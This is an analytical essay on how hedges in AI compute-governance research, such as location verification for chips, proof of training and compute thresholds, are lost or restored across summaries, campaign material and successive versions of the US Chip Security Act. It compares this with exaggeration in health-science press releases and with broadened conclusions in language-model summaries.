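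Cryptographers are trying to use zero-knowledge proofs to prove claims about training without revealing the data or the model. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, recent work "begins to formalize and prototype" such proofs. In October, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, called a proof of the full training process "prohibitively expensive" for large language models. They instead proved how well a finished model performs on text that an auditor chooses. This took 131 seconds for the operations they covered in a 13-billion-parameter model. Because the proof covers only the finished model, the work it requires doesn't grow with the length of training, but it also can't show how much computation the developer used.

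Some authors use "attestation" in a weaker sense. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a system in which a developer signs a list of the data, code and type of chip behind a model, and the signature ties the list to the exact model file. This prevents anyone from swapping the file but does not show that the list is true. A policy writer who cited the system as proof of how a model was trained would be overstating what it shows.

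### What do the feasibility ratings rest on?

Policy readers are more likely to come across these ideas in a table of ratings than in the technical papers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* contains dozens of such ratings. Scher and Thiergart rated a chip registry "High" and achievable in under a year. They also rated ping-based tracking "High", but estimated that it would take two to four years to put into place. They rated proof of a training transcript "Medium" and estimated that it would take one to three years.

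"High" meant that they knew of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" meant that some innovation was necessary, but that fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. They assumed political will comparable to the US response to the September 11 attacks. In an appendix, they called these "very optimistic assumptions" and described the ratings as quick estimates in which they mostly had "low confidence". Someone who copied a row from the main text would omit all of this, though the executive summary does call the estimates rough.

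Many of the ratings come with a list of earlier work. The list for ping-based tracking consists of Aarne and colleagues' CNAS report and Brass and Aarne's IAPS report, neither of which involved testing a chip. The rating adds the judgement of two more authors, who had also talked to experts, but no measurement. The list for training transcripts includes Choi and colleagues, so that rating has some experimental evidence from small models behind it. Even so, Scher and Thiergart noted that it might be impossible to know that a transcript was the only one that fitted.

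The rating also covers only one part of Shavit's plan. The raters estimated one to five years for another part, logging weights on the chip, and one to six years for a third, a data centre that both sides trust. A system that needs all three will take at least as long as the slowest.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) described six independent "layers" of verification. Three use technology, and the others use whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. They drew on published research and 18 interviews in which they asked experts to look for errors and omissions. They expected the technical layers to be "circumventable until there is substantial progress" in research. Someone who reads only the abstract will still see the main caveat, that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested".

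*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is based on a workshop held in August 2024. It describes how a chip could count its own operations and sign the total, and how a developer might evade this by splitting the work among several data centres. It gives no feasibility ratings and reports no tests of its own. Each topic ends with a list of open questions, including how to make secure computing work across many chips at once, as large training runs require.

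In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms. Chip registries were rated "near-term", while proof of training and on-chip metering (counting operations on the chip) were rated "requires R&D", which Ansari defined as technically plausible but without working prototypes. Ansari based the ratings on the literature and, where sources disagreed, followed the more conservative one.

| Report | Proof of training | Chip registry | Basis |
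|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Medium, 1–3 years | High, under 1 year | Literature, discussions with experts |
| Baker and colleagues | Unsolved technical problems | Not rated separately | Literature, 18 interviews |
| O'Gara and colleagues | Open research questions | Not rated | Workshop |
| Ansari | Requires R&D | Near-term | Literature |

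At least one of Ansari's ratings is based on a test, in which classifiers used data such as power consumption and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Ansari rated the method as deployable with cooperative cloud companies, but warned that nobody had systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work. Researchers have since started to collect data suitable for such tests. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), from November, cites a dataset of electrical measurements from Nvidia H200 chips in which some of the training is hidden among other declared work. Other projects have yet to be built, such as the device for recording a cluster's network traffic that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents as a "schematic design".

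The four reports broadly agree, but they are not independent. Kulp co-wrote two of them, and Scher and Thiergart thanked Kulp, Baker and others who co-wrote those two for discussion or feedback. All four cite Shavit. Their agreement is good evidence of what specialists thought between 2024 and 2026, but weaker evidence that the mechanisms would work.

### Where the hedge survived, and where it did not

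Shavit's main caveat lasted longer than Brass and Aarne's. Ansari's paper quoted Shavit's phrase about future work in full but left out "seems" when quoting Brass and Aarne on location. Perhaps Shavit's wording was harder to trim. Shavit had no positive finding to report about transcripts, whereas "seems" was a single word in front of one.

The caveat is missing from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds a registry of chip locations in seven and cryptographic proof of training in four. In describing how such agreements could work, Koopmanschap and Barten write that proof-of-training protocols "verify what was run in a privacy-preserving way". They cite Shavit, who defined what such a protocol would have to do and left others to find one. The citation leads to the right paper, so a reader would have to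 open that paper to notice the problem.

The slip weakens Koopmanschap and Barten's argument only slightly, because they also relied on inspectors, cameras and, as a last resort, cutting the power to a data centre. But anyone who quotes the sentence from their paper will be citing a confident, present-tense claim that gives no sign the problem is unsolved.

### The threshold of 10^26 operations

Compute thresholds went into law without any of this technology. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This is the best-known US threshold, and is roughly what 3,200 H100s could do in a year at the speed Shavit assumed. The figure was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department defined the technical conditions for reporting.

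That condition made the number provisional, but the number remained in use after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then California's legislature had used 10^26 in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports the same figure in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of US export rules, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives it as the threshold in SB 53, a later California law. When O'Gara and colleagues described the order, they gave the number but did not mention that it was provisional.

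One rationale for the 10^26 threshold depends on how much compute frontier models used when it was set. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) places 10^26 above the frontier of the time, where new capabilities would be hard to predict. It places 10^25 at the frontier, where models might already be dangerous, and warns that 10^24 could burden developers unnecessarily. On this reasoning, 10^26 was meant to cover the next generation of models but not current ones. The European Union chose 10^25 for its AI Act, so the choice is partly a judgement about how cautious to be.

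As developers use more computation to train models, a fixed threshold stops singling out those at the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 81 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 will exceed 10^25 FLOP. Regulators would then have many more models to examine, including some well behind the frontier.

Critics also object that computation is a poor measure of danger, because better data and more efficient methods can make a model more capable without more computation. Ansari adds that a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, or let a model compute for longer when it answers. Although *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for thresholds as a way to pause AI development, it calls them an "indirect" proxy for risk and predicts that innovation will make any fixed number outdated. It cites the AI Act,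 which lets the European Commission update the threshold without full parliamentary approval.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) argues for compute thresholds mainly because they can easily, "albeit imperfectly", pick out models that may be dangerous. Developers can estimate the computation before they begin training, which gives a regulator time to act. This is a good argument for using a threshold to decide which models deserve a closer look. It is much weaker if the law treats every model below the threshold as safe, or if nobody updates the threshold.

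Enforcement is also difficult. Ansari found that the EU and US rules relied on figures that developers reported themselves, and that there was no independent technical way to check them. Even honest figures can differ, depending on whether they include the calculations that chips often repeat during training to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run that a developer counts as 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5 × 10^25 on the chips. Near a threshold, the counting method could determine whether the law applies.

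### Why did the ideas end up in different places?

Compute thresholds probably advanced furthest into legislation because they required no new technology. A legislature can set a number and require developers to count their own compute. Proof of training would make that number enforceable, but it is the least mature of these ideas. The Chip Security Act as introduced required only a study of whether workload verification, the nearest equivalent to proof of training, was feasible.

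Technical maturity explains only part of the pattern, though. Scher and Thiergart thought a chip registry could be ready in under a year and ping-based tracking in two to four years. Yet the bill as introduced required location verification and left the record of chips optional.

Part of the reason is that the bill targets smuggling, so its sponsors had less use for proof of what someone had trained. Brass and Aarne's summary also gave advocates a finding, a price and the promise of near-term results, all of which fit in a sentence. Shavit's abstract has no price or date, and the plan takes several pages to explain.

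## What do the bills keep of the hedges?

The binding clauses of the Chip Security Act became more cautious as the bill moved through Congress, even while campaigners were calling the technology proven. The May 2025 version would have required location verification within 180 days. By June 2026 Bill Huizenga, its lead House sponsor, was proposing that the Commerce Department first study which methods work and then require only what the study supported.

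The Business Times reported on 9 December that the measure was part of the House's final text of the NDAA, the annual defence bill, and that Congress was on track to pass it within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

### Opinions without numbers

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Chip Security Act* begins with a sense of Congress section of five opinions. It has no findings and cites no research. Two of the opinions are about the expected effects of "chip security mechanisms", the bill's general term for location checks and similar safeguards. According to these opinions, the mechanisms "will improve compliance with the export control laws" but only "may help with the detection of smuggling".

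These two levels of confidence are hard to reconcile. A location check improves compliance mainly by catching or deterring smugglers, so if it only may catch them, nobody can be sure that it will improve compliance. The drafters may have been thinking of honest companies, which could learn from the check that a distributor had resold their chips. Brass and Aarne were also most confident about owners who had little wish to cheat. The text contains no such explanation, though, and the mismatch would have had no legal effect in a sense of Congress.

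The sponsors did not put an estimate of smuggled chips in the bill either. In June 2025, a witness told a House committee that 100,000 chips had reached China. A month later, the sponsors added a sixth opinion, that illegal diversion "is a significant and growing issue". Epoch AI's later estimates are consistent with this claim, which is much easier to defend than a single number.

Congress has written contested estimates into law before. According to the findings of the Trafficking Victims Protection Act of 2000, each year traffickers move at least 700,000 people within or across national borders and bring approximately 50,000 women and children into the United States. The findings cite no source for either number. A 1999 report by Amy O'Neill Richard, for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, had put the US figure at 45,000 to 50,000, so the law kept only the top of the range.

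In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined a newer government estimate that traffickers took 600,000 to 800,000 people across borders each year. It called such estimates questionable, partly because one person had developed the government's figure without documenting all the work. The GAO was criticising a later estimate, so it did not directly refute the numbers in the law. But by 2004 the State Department had cut its estimate for the United States to between 14,500 and 17,500, and the US Code still contains the figure of 50,000. If the Chip Security Act's sponsors had put 100,000 chips in a finding, that number could also have stayed in the law after the evidence stopped supporting it.

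### "Feasible and appropriate", within 180 days

The main hedge in the introduced bill is in its operative text. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" covered chips to have mechanisms that "implement location verification" before anyone exports them. The Secretary must do this "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment".

A hedge has a different function in a law than in a paper. Brass and Aarne wrote "seems" to show how sure they were, while "feasible" in the bill leaves what is feasible to be decided later. The bill does not say who decides, but the Secretary would have to write the requirement and so would make that decision, in practice through BIS. The Secretary would have almost no guidance, because none of the bill's seven definitions covers location verification, and the bill sets no minimum accuracy, limit on false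 alarms or standard for tamper resistance.

The reference to the date of enactment protects chip makers, because the Secretary could not rely on a technique that might become ready later. But "shall require" also presupposes that at least one technique is feasible on that day. The bill does not state that one is, and it has no instructions for what to do if none is.

The deadline makes that claim more demanding. Scher and Thiergart estimated that ping-based tracking would take two to four years to implement, and CNAS thought adequate hardware security would take 18 months to four years. In 180 days, a Secretary could probably have required a basic software check, an inspection scheme or both, but probably not a system that could withstand a determined smuggler.

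The bill does call for a study of tampering. Within a year, the Secretary would have to examine the "feasibility, reliability, and effectiveness" of ways to prevent it and estimate the cost of defeating the safeguards on a large scale. Those questions are worth asking about a location check, but the study was meant to choose additional mechanisms, and its answers would have been due about six months after the check became compulsory.

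### More time and more ways to comply

The first revision is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July. An ANS, or "amendment in the nature of a substitute", replaces a bill's whole text. The draft extended the deadline from 180 days to one year, which made the requirement easier to meet but added no caveat about whether the method works.

The draft also added examples of what counts as a chip security mechanism:

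- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site
- periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company that it can account for all its chips, if it keeps continuous and secure control of them
- "ping-based location verification" through a trusted "landmark" server
- other methods that the Secretary finds can establish a chip's location "with significant confidence"

The third example is the clearest trace of the research in any version of the bill. "Landmark" is the researchers' term, and neither it nor "ping" appears in the introduced text. The wording suggests that someone familiar with the research contributed to the draft, but it doesn't identify a particular paper. When the bill first named the method, it listed it as one of several options.

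The choice of methods partly restores a technical reservation. A chip that is in Seoul, where it should be, may reply too slowly for a landmark to rule out China, but an inspector can still go and count the chips. Audits have weaknesses too, as the allegedly relabelled dummy servers in the Super Micro case show. The draft doesn't say why it includes audits, so the drafters may have wanted to help companies that dislike pings as much as to deal with slow networks.

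Another new clause provides that nothing in the act directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing or a hardware-based location check. The introduced bill had required the Secretary to study how to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The new clause limits only what the act requires and doesn't stop the Secretary from using other legal powers. But it makes the Secretary less likely to require the hardened hardware that CNAS considered necessary against well-equipped attackers.

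Huizenga then tried to attach the measure to the defence bill for fiscal year 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), dated 29 August, changed the required mechanism from one that had to "implement" location verification to one that "permits" it. A chip that could respond to a landmark would arguably comply, even if it was never asked to respond.

Workload verification had also disappeared from the list of methods to study. The June 2026 amendment also omits it, although the Secretary may add "any other method" to the study.

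The August text was unfinished. It is labeled "Discussion Draft" and still contains a drafter's question about the register of chips: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" It would have given the Secretary two years to complete an assessment but only one year to report the results to Congress. The measure did not become law that year.

### A narrower question in March 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further substitute on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to 0. The count comes from the bill-tracking page *HR-3447-119*, where the description of the bill is a guess "based on its title and category" rather than its text. According to that description, the bill would probably impose rules on the sourcing of microchips for critical systems.

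The committee's main clause, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), requires a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to "destinations of concern". The earlier versions of the bill called for location verification, which could mean establishing where a chip is rather than whether it has been diverted.

This is close to Brass and Aarne's distinction between the general problem and the anti-smuggling problem, which their executive summary and most of the later campaign material omitted. The change is the clearest case of a technical reservation reappearing in a bill, though nothing in the clause shows that the drafters took it from the report.

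The committee's clause also adds the phrase "to the maximum extent practicable". This gives the Secretary some room if no mechanism is fully reliable, but also pushes the Secretary to go as far as is practical. The phrase is a general legal hedge with no technical content, so an official could invoke it because of slow networks, high costs or objections from an ally.

FDD Action also used the phrase "reliable verification" in the alert it sent to committee members the day before the vote, probably because its staff had seen the substitute. The committee's text makes reliability a condition that a mechanism has to meet, but the alert presents it as a result that location verification will "ensure" and doesn't mention practicability. So a hedge can also disappear when campaigners describe a bill that contains it.

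### A study before the requirement

Huizenga proposed the measure again as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, has no sense of Congress at all. It begins with an assessment, which the Secretary would have to start on the day of enactment. The schedule has four steps:

1. On the first day, the Secretary begins to identify possible mechanisms, analyse their costs and consult companies, security experts and researchers.
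2. Within 210 days, the Secretary reports to Congress and names the mechanisms that the department plans to propose.
3. Within 270 days, the Secretary publishes proposed regulations.
4. Within one year, the Secretary issues a final rule and begins to require the mechanisms.

The requirement in the fourth step applies only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" from the assessment. This phrase replaces "to the maximum extent practicable" in the committee's text. The Secretary has 30 more days to complete the study than the introduced bill allowed for the whole requirement.

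| Version | Deadline | What the mechanism must do | Limit on the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, May 2025 | 180 days | "implement location verification" | "feasible and appropriate" |
| Draft substitute, July 2025 | One year | "implement location verification" | "feasible and appropriate" |
| NDAA amendment, August 2025 | One year | "permits location verification" | "feasible and appropriate" |
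| Committee text, March 2026 | One year | Enable "reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted the chip | The same, plus "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| NDAA amendment, June 2026 | One year | Enable "reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted the chip | "feasible and appropriate", plus consistency with the Secretary's recommendations |

The opening assessment is the most substantial hedge in any version, because someone has to look for evidence before the duty begins. But the Secretary must recommend a feasible and cost-effective set of mechanisms that "would effectively detect diversion and smuggling", and the amendment makes no provision for a finding that no such set exists.

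It doesn't require a field test either. The Secretary could complete the assessment using published papers and companies' comments, many of which rest on the same few measurements. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reported that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had also published an assessment by October 2026. Oddly, the techniques must also be feasible on the date of enactment, so the Secretary would be reporting on technology as it stood seven months earlier and would have to leave later improvements for a separate review.

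That review, due within two years and then annually for three more, includes the study of tampering. As in 2025, the estimate of what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms comes after the first requirement. Under the introduced bill, the Secretary "shall" require any additional mechanisms the study showed to be appropriate, but the June amendment changed "shall" to "may".

A less conspicuous clause comes closer to Brass and Aarne's warning about false alarms. The introduced bill required a company to report "credible information" that a chip was somewhere other than its licensed location. Under the June amendment, the final rule may require a report when a mechanism fails "to confirm" that nobody has diverted the chip, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This wording accurately describes a slow reply, which leaves diversion possible without proving it. If half of the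 correctly located chips failed the check, BIS could still receive a very large number of reports, but the time for checking might remove some of them.

The Secretary would again have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. "Destinations of concern" are the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China and North Korea, and any others the Secretary adds. In Brass and Aarne's Tokyo example, the distance limit alone did not exclude North Korea, but they thought it extremely unlikely that a chip there could reply so quickly. Under the amendment, the Secretary would have to decide whether "extremely unlikely" counts as reliable verification.

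Companies would have few ways to challenge the answer in court, because the amendment applies a section of the Export Control Reform Act that exempts export-control decisions from the usual judicial review. They could ask for a waiver on the grounds of harm to US competitiveness and national security, combined with competition from foreign chips, but not for technical failure alone.

### Why did the wording change?

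None of the versions includes a reason for its changes. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), lengthened the deadlines. This is plausible, but Rehman offers no evidence and describes the post as "not deeply researched".

In March 2026 the SIA called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The one-year deadline and the audit option were already in the July 2025 draft, so that statement cannot explain them, although earlier private lobbying could. The June 2026 amendment came three months after the statement and would meet much of the objection by putting a study first. This timing is consistent with the SIA having influenced the text but does not establish it.

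The same MIT Technology Review article quotes Bill Foster, a cosponsor, as saying that Nvidia's representatives privately reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. If Foster's account is right, at least one sponsor thought the measures were feasible while the text was becoming more cautious, so the changes may have been concessions to win votes rather than a sign of doubt about the technology. They would still have a technical effect, because an assessment can uncover a problem whatever the reason for adding it.

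### The complaint that the bill is too slow

Rehman makes the opposite objection to the hedges, arguing that the deadlines in the committee's text are "far too long" and that some are longer than Rehman expects it to take to develop powerful AI. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the deadlines are easy to check. If the June schedule became law in December 2026, the first requirement could arrive as late as December 2027. The first review of improvements could take until December 2028, and the Secretary would then have two more years to require them.

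Waiting for the study could let smugglers move many more chips. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that they moved nearly 300,000 in 2025. The requirement also applies to chips that companies export or transfer after it takes effect, so chips that left the country during the study could remain abroad without any mechanism unless someone transferred them again. A basic check imposed after 180 days might have covered many of these, even if it stopped only the less capable smugglers.

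Rehman also notes that the deadlines are maximums, so the Commerce Department could act sooner. The June amendment lets it do so without imposing one method everywhere, since the requirements may "vary by geographical region and by party". The department could begin with pings where landmarks are close and use audits elsewhere. This resembles the staged rollout CNAS recommended in January 2024, except that CNAS wanted to begin where smuggling was most likely.

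Rehman's other complaint is about the audits, which need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can borrow chips or bring back missing ones for the day. CNAS and Shavit both proposed random inspections for this reason. The committee's definition allows random visits but doesn't require them, so a regulator could satisfy it with announced annual inspections.

### The December 2026 text

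In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures, including this one, to the defence bill. The House passed its version on 22 July, according to *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (Ripon Advance, 2026). In mid-November, the chip measures were still only under consideration for the Senate's version.

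The bills then moved quickly. In early December, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether he had knowingly helped divert chips to China. The Business Times reported that criticism of Huang and of Nvidia's compliance "propelled lawmakers to back the package". Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had approved the three bills just before leading the hearing, which allowed them to be included. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill. The article mentions no new test of location verification among the reasons for the change.

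The final House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), runs to more than 4,000 pages. In the Reuters article *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) summarised the chip-security part as "new requirements for businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling", but did not report whether the study, the audit option or the waiver had survived from June. If the June schedule survived and the bill becomes law in mid-December, the Secretary's report on which mechanisms are feasible will be due in July 2027.

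## At which hops do the hedges disappear?

Most of the hedges on these claims disappeared either between the body of a report and its summary or between a report and the campaign pages that drew on it. The summaries often already left out the limits on what a location check can do and whom it can stop. The range for the number of smuggled chips lasted longer, until a witness and a campaign group each quoted a single figure. The Chip Security Act's drafters then put some conditions back.

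| Hop | Location checks are feasible | Number of smuggled chips | Threshold of 10^26 operations | Training attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body to summary | Weakened: "seems" stays, limits on scope and cheating go | Kept: the summary is more careful than the body | No such hop | Weakened: unsolved problems become "narrow technical challenges" |
| Summary to secondary report | Weakened, then lost: "seems" survives one report but not the next | Kept: an article calls the figure "very imprecise" | Lost: the number appears without its provisional status | Mostly kept, lost in one paper |
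| Report to campaign page or press | Weakened in the press, lost on campaign pages | Kept in the press, lost on a campaign page | No example | No example |
| Report to testimony or letter | Weakened: general caution stays, technical limits go | Lost in June 2025, restored in April 2026 | No example | No example |
| Any of these to bill text | Restored in part: "feasible and appropriate", later a study | No figure in the bill | Lost: California reused the number without the federal order's condition | Kept: a study only, later dropped |

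Only 14 of the 20 entries compare two texts, and nine of those concern location checks or smuggling. Campaigners might have treated thresholds and training attestation the same way, but there are no examples of this. The California entry is the least certain, because a state law can include its own procedure for revising a number.

### Which kind of hedge goes first?

The hedges in these documents are of five kinds:

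- A numerical range, such as 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips.
- A condition, such as CNAS's wording in 2023 that smugglers could move thousands of chips a year "if they aim to do so".
- A limit of scope, such as Brass and Aarne's distinction between showing that a chip is outside a restricted country and finding a chip anywhere.
- A threat model, which describes the adversaries a method is supposed to withstand.
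- The absence of a test, such as a remark that accuracy "requires empirical validation".

The word "seems" doesn't fit any of these, because it signals doubt without specifying what is in doubt. It lasted a little longer than the detailed hedges, probably because it is so short.

Caveats about scope and threat model are the first to disappear, between a report's body and its executive summary. Brass and Aarne's report for IAPS includes both in the body and neither in the summary. The unsigned implementation plan also leaves them out of its summary, which lists the "common evasion tactics" that the system would defeat, such as false location reports and VPNs. Only the body mentions that a smuggler with a private fibre or satellite link might succeed, and that the system cannot help when an adversary uses cloud-based chips in a permitted country.

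Conditions can disappear just as early. The plan's body recommends slowing down or switching off chips that fail the check, but only after "thorough validation" of the system's accuracy and security. The summary recommends the same penalty as a "powerful" incentive and doesn't mention the validation requirement.

In the shortest hop, a hedge disappears within a single page of the IAPS report. Brass and Aarne wrote that setting up the landmark servers would not be exorbitantly expensive for a government agency, considering that several dozen at most would probably be enough. A display quotation on the same page repeats the sentence but replaces the part about several dozen with an ellipsis. IAPS later raised its estimate to between 100 and 500 servers, so the ellipsis removed the assumption that most needed checking. Another display quotation in the report keeps its hedge that sophisticated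 adversaries could probably get around the check.

The range on the smuggling estimate survived better. CNAS kept it in the press release, though a single number would have been easier to quote. But an earlier interview gave a different range. AI Frontiers reported that Grunewald had told The Economist that smuggled chips made up "between a tenth and a half" of China's capacity for training AI models. The paper Grunewald and Fist published a few weeks later gave 1 to 40%, with a median of 10%, so the low end of the interview range was the paper's median. Grunewald may have been using an earlier version of the model.

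Attribution, another kind of caution, can also disappear. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund states as fact that smugglers moved over $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. In *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, Huizenga gave a House hearing what appears to be the same figure but credited it to the Financial Times, so listeners could tell that it came from a newspaper investigation and not from a court or an agency.

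These findings rest on four claims and a few dozen documents. The evidence that hedges about scope and threat model disappear first is weaker still, because it comes from two reports about one technique, and the later report builds on the earlier one. In two counterexamples, Reuel and colleagues kept a warning about combined attacks when they described how to prove what data a model was trained on, and Baker and colleagues put their main caveat in the abstract. Both groups were writing at least partly for technical researchers, so whether a hedge is kept may depend more on the audience than on the position of the hop.

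### From journal article to press release to news

Researchers have measured similar steps in health science, where there are far more documents to compare. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with the journal article it described and with any news stories about it, 668 in total.

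The researchers looked for three kinds of exaggeration and graded the wording of each claim. For claims about causes they used a seven-point scale, on which "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" ranks below "drinking wine increases cancer risk". They counted a press release or news story as exaggerated only if it went further than the research article. The scale therefore measures much the same change as the loss of a hedge.

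| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated after an exaggerated release | News stories that exaggerated after a release that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claiming a cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal or cell research to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration was already in the university press releases. Scientists help write these releases, so the hop from paper to press release resembles the hop from a report's body to its summary. The study is observational, though, and journalists might have heard the same exaggeration by interviewing the scientists, even without the releases.

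Exaggeration didn't seem to bring much more attention. News outlets covered 57% of the press releases that overstated a cause and 50% of those that did not, a difference small enough to be chance. Caveats didn't seem to deter journalists either. Among releases about correlations, 69% of those with a caveat about cause received coverage, compared with 51% of those without one. Few releases had caveats, so this is weak evidence that caveats increase coverage, but it doesn't suggest that they reduce it.

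Press offices may have responded to the finding. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of relevant press releases that overstated causation fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015. The fall may have had other causes, and the corresponding drop in overstatements in news stories was not statistically significant.

### How small losses add up

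An invented example shows what happens over several hops. Suppose each hop keeps a given hedge with probability 0.8, whatever happened at the hops before it. The chance that the hedge survives four hops is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41,

so about 41% of hedges would reach the last document. If the source paper had five hedges, a reader at the end would see about two of them on average, and would have roughly a 1% chance of seeing all five. An author who wrote that last document directly from the source paper would keep each hedge with probability 0.8, because there would be only one hop.

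The 0.8 is made up, but the health research suggests it is not absurd. For causal claims, 67% of press releases stayed within the wording of the journal article, as did 82% of the news stories based on those releases.

In practice, hedges don't disappear independently. The IAPS executive summary left out several at once, and Moolenaar restored a range that an earlier witness had dropped. Citation chains also branch, so a hedge missing from a summary affects more readers than one missing from a single campaign page. Restoring a sentence to the summary would therefore usually do more good than correcting any one later document.

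### Five sentences about hospital patients

Medicine has a notorious example of a finding repeated without the limits on its scope. In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the New England Journal of Medicine reporting a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital inpatients. Becker notes in a BMJ editorial that only about a third of those patients had received narcotics.

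Leung and colleagues (2017) examined all 608 citations of the letter that they could find up to March 2017. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing author had presented the letter's conclusions. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, 72% of the citations used the letter as evidence that opioid pain treatment rarely led to addiction, and 81% (491 articles, according to The Washington Times, 2017) did not mention that the patients were in hospital. The number of citations rose sharply in the mid-1990s, after the long-acting opioid OxyContin came onto the market.

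The missing words mattered because a low addiction rate among hospital patients, who may take an opioid for a few days under supervision, is poor evidence about people with chronic pain, who may take it at home for months. The Action Fund left out a similar limit when it said location checks were precise to about 50 miles, without saying that the figure applied only to well-connected regions.

The letter is five sentences long and takes under a minute to read, so lack of time cannot explain the error. Many authors may have copied the reference from another paper without opening the letter. Leung and colleagues studied this extreme case because of the harm that followed, so 81% is not a typical rate of loss.

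*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) gives a better idea of what is typical. Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations, meaning statements an author attributes to a source, against the sources. They estimated that 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. The rate has not improved since researchers began measuring it in the 1980s.

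If each citation had an 8% chance of containing a serious error, independent of the others, a chain of four would contain at least one about 28% of the time. But results varied so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find a total error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. The figures also cover all kinds of errors, not just lost hedges. For example, one author wrote of "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Most of the 46 studies checked research articles in journals, so they provide little evidence about think-tank reports.

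### Summaries by language models

People who once read the authors' own summary may now ask a language model for one. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broadened if the summary dropped a quantity such as "75%" so that a result seemed to apply to everyone, changed a finding from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

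ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 broadened conclusions in 26 to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. The Claude models did so in at most 20%. Summaries written under an instruction to be accurate were, on average, somewhat more likely to contain broad conclusions. The models' most common change was to drop a quantity, which would turn "10,000 to several hundred thousand" into "smuggling is rampant".

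The newest models in the study date from early 2025 and developers have since replaced them, so these rates are not a reliable guide to the models of late 2026. The comparison with people is likely to stay useful for longer. Specialists had summarised the same 100 medical articles for a physicians' digest, and their summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions, so a text can evidently be shortened without broadening its claims. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'.

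Policy briefs are harder to write because the writer must also explain what a finding means for a decision. *Sci2Pol* (2025) introduced a test of how well language models turn papers into policy briefs and found that the models often left out essential details, including a study's numbers.

### How policy documents restate research

Governments get much of their science secondhand. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026) sorts policy documents into 17 issue areas. In 13 of them, when government organisations cited policy documents that draw on science, those documents came most often from think tanks. If a think tank drops a hedge, many official documents may therefore lack it too.

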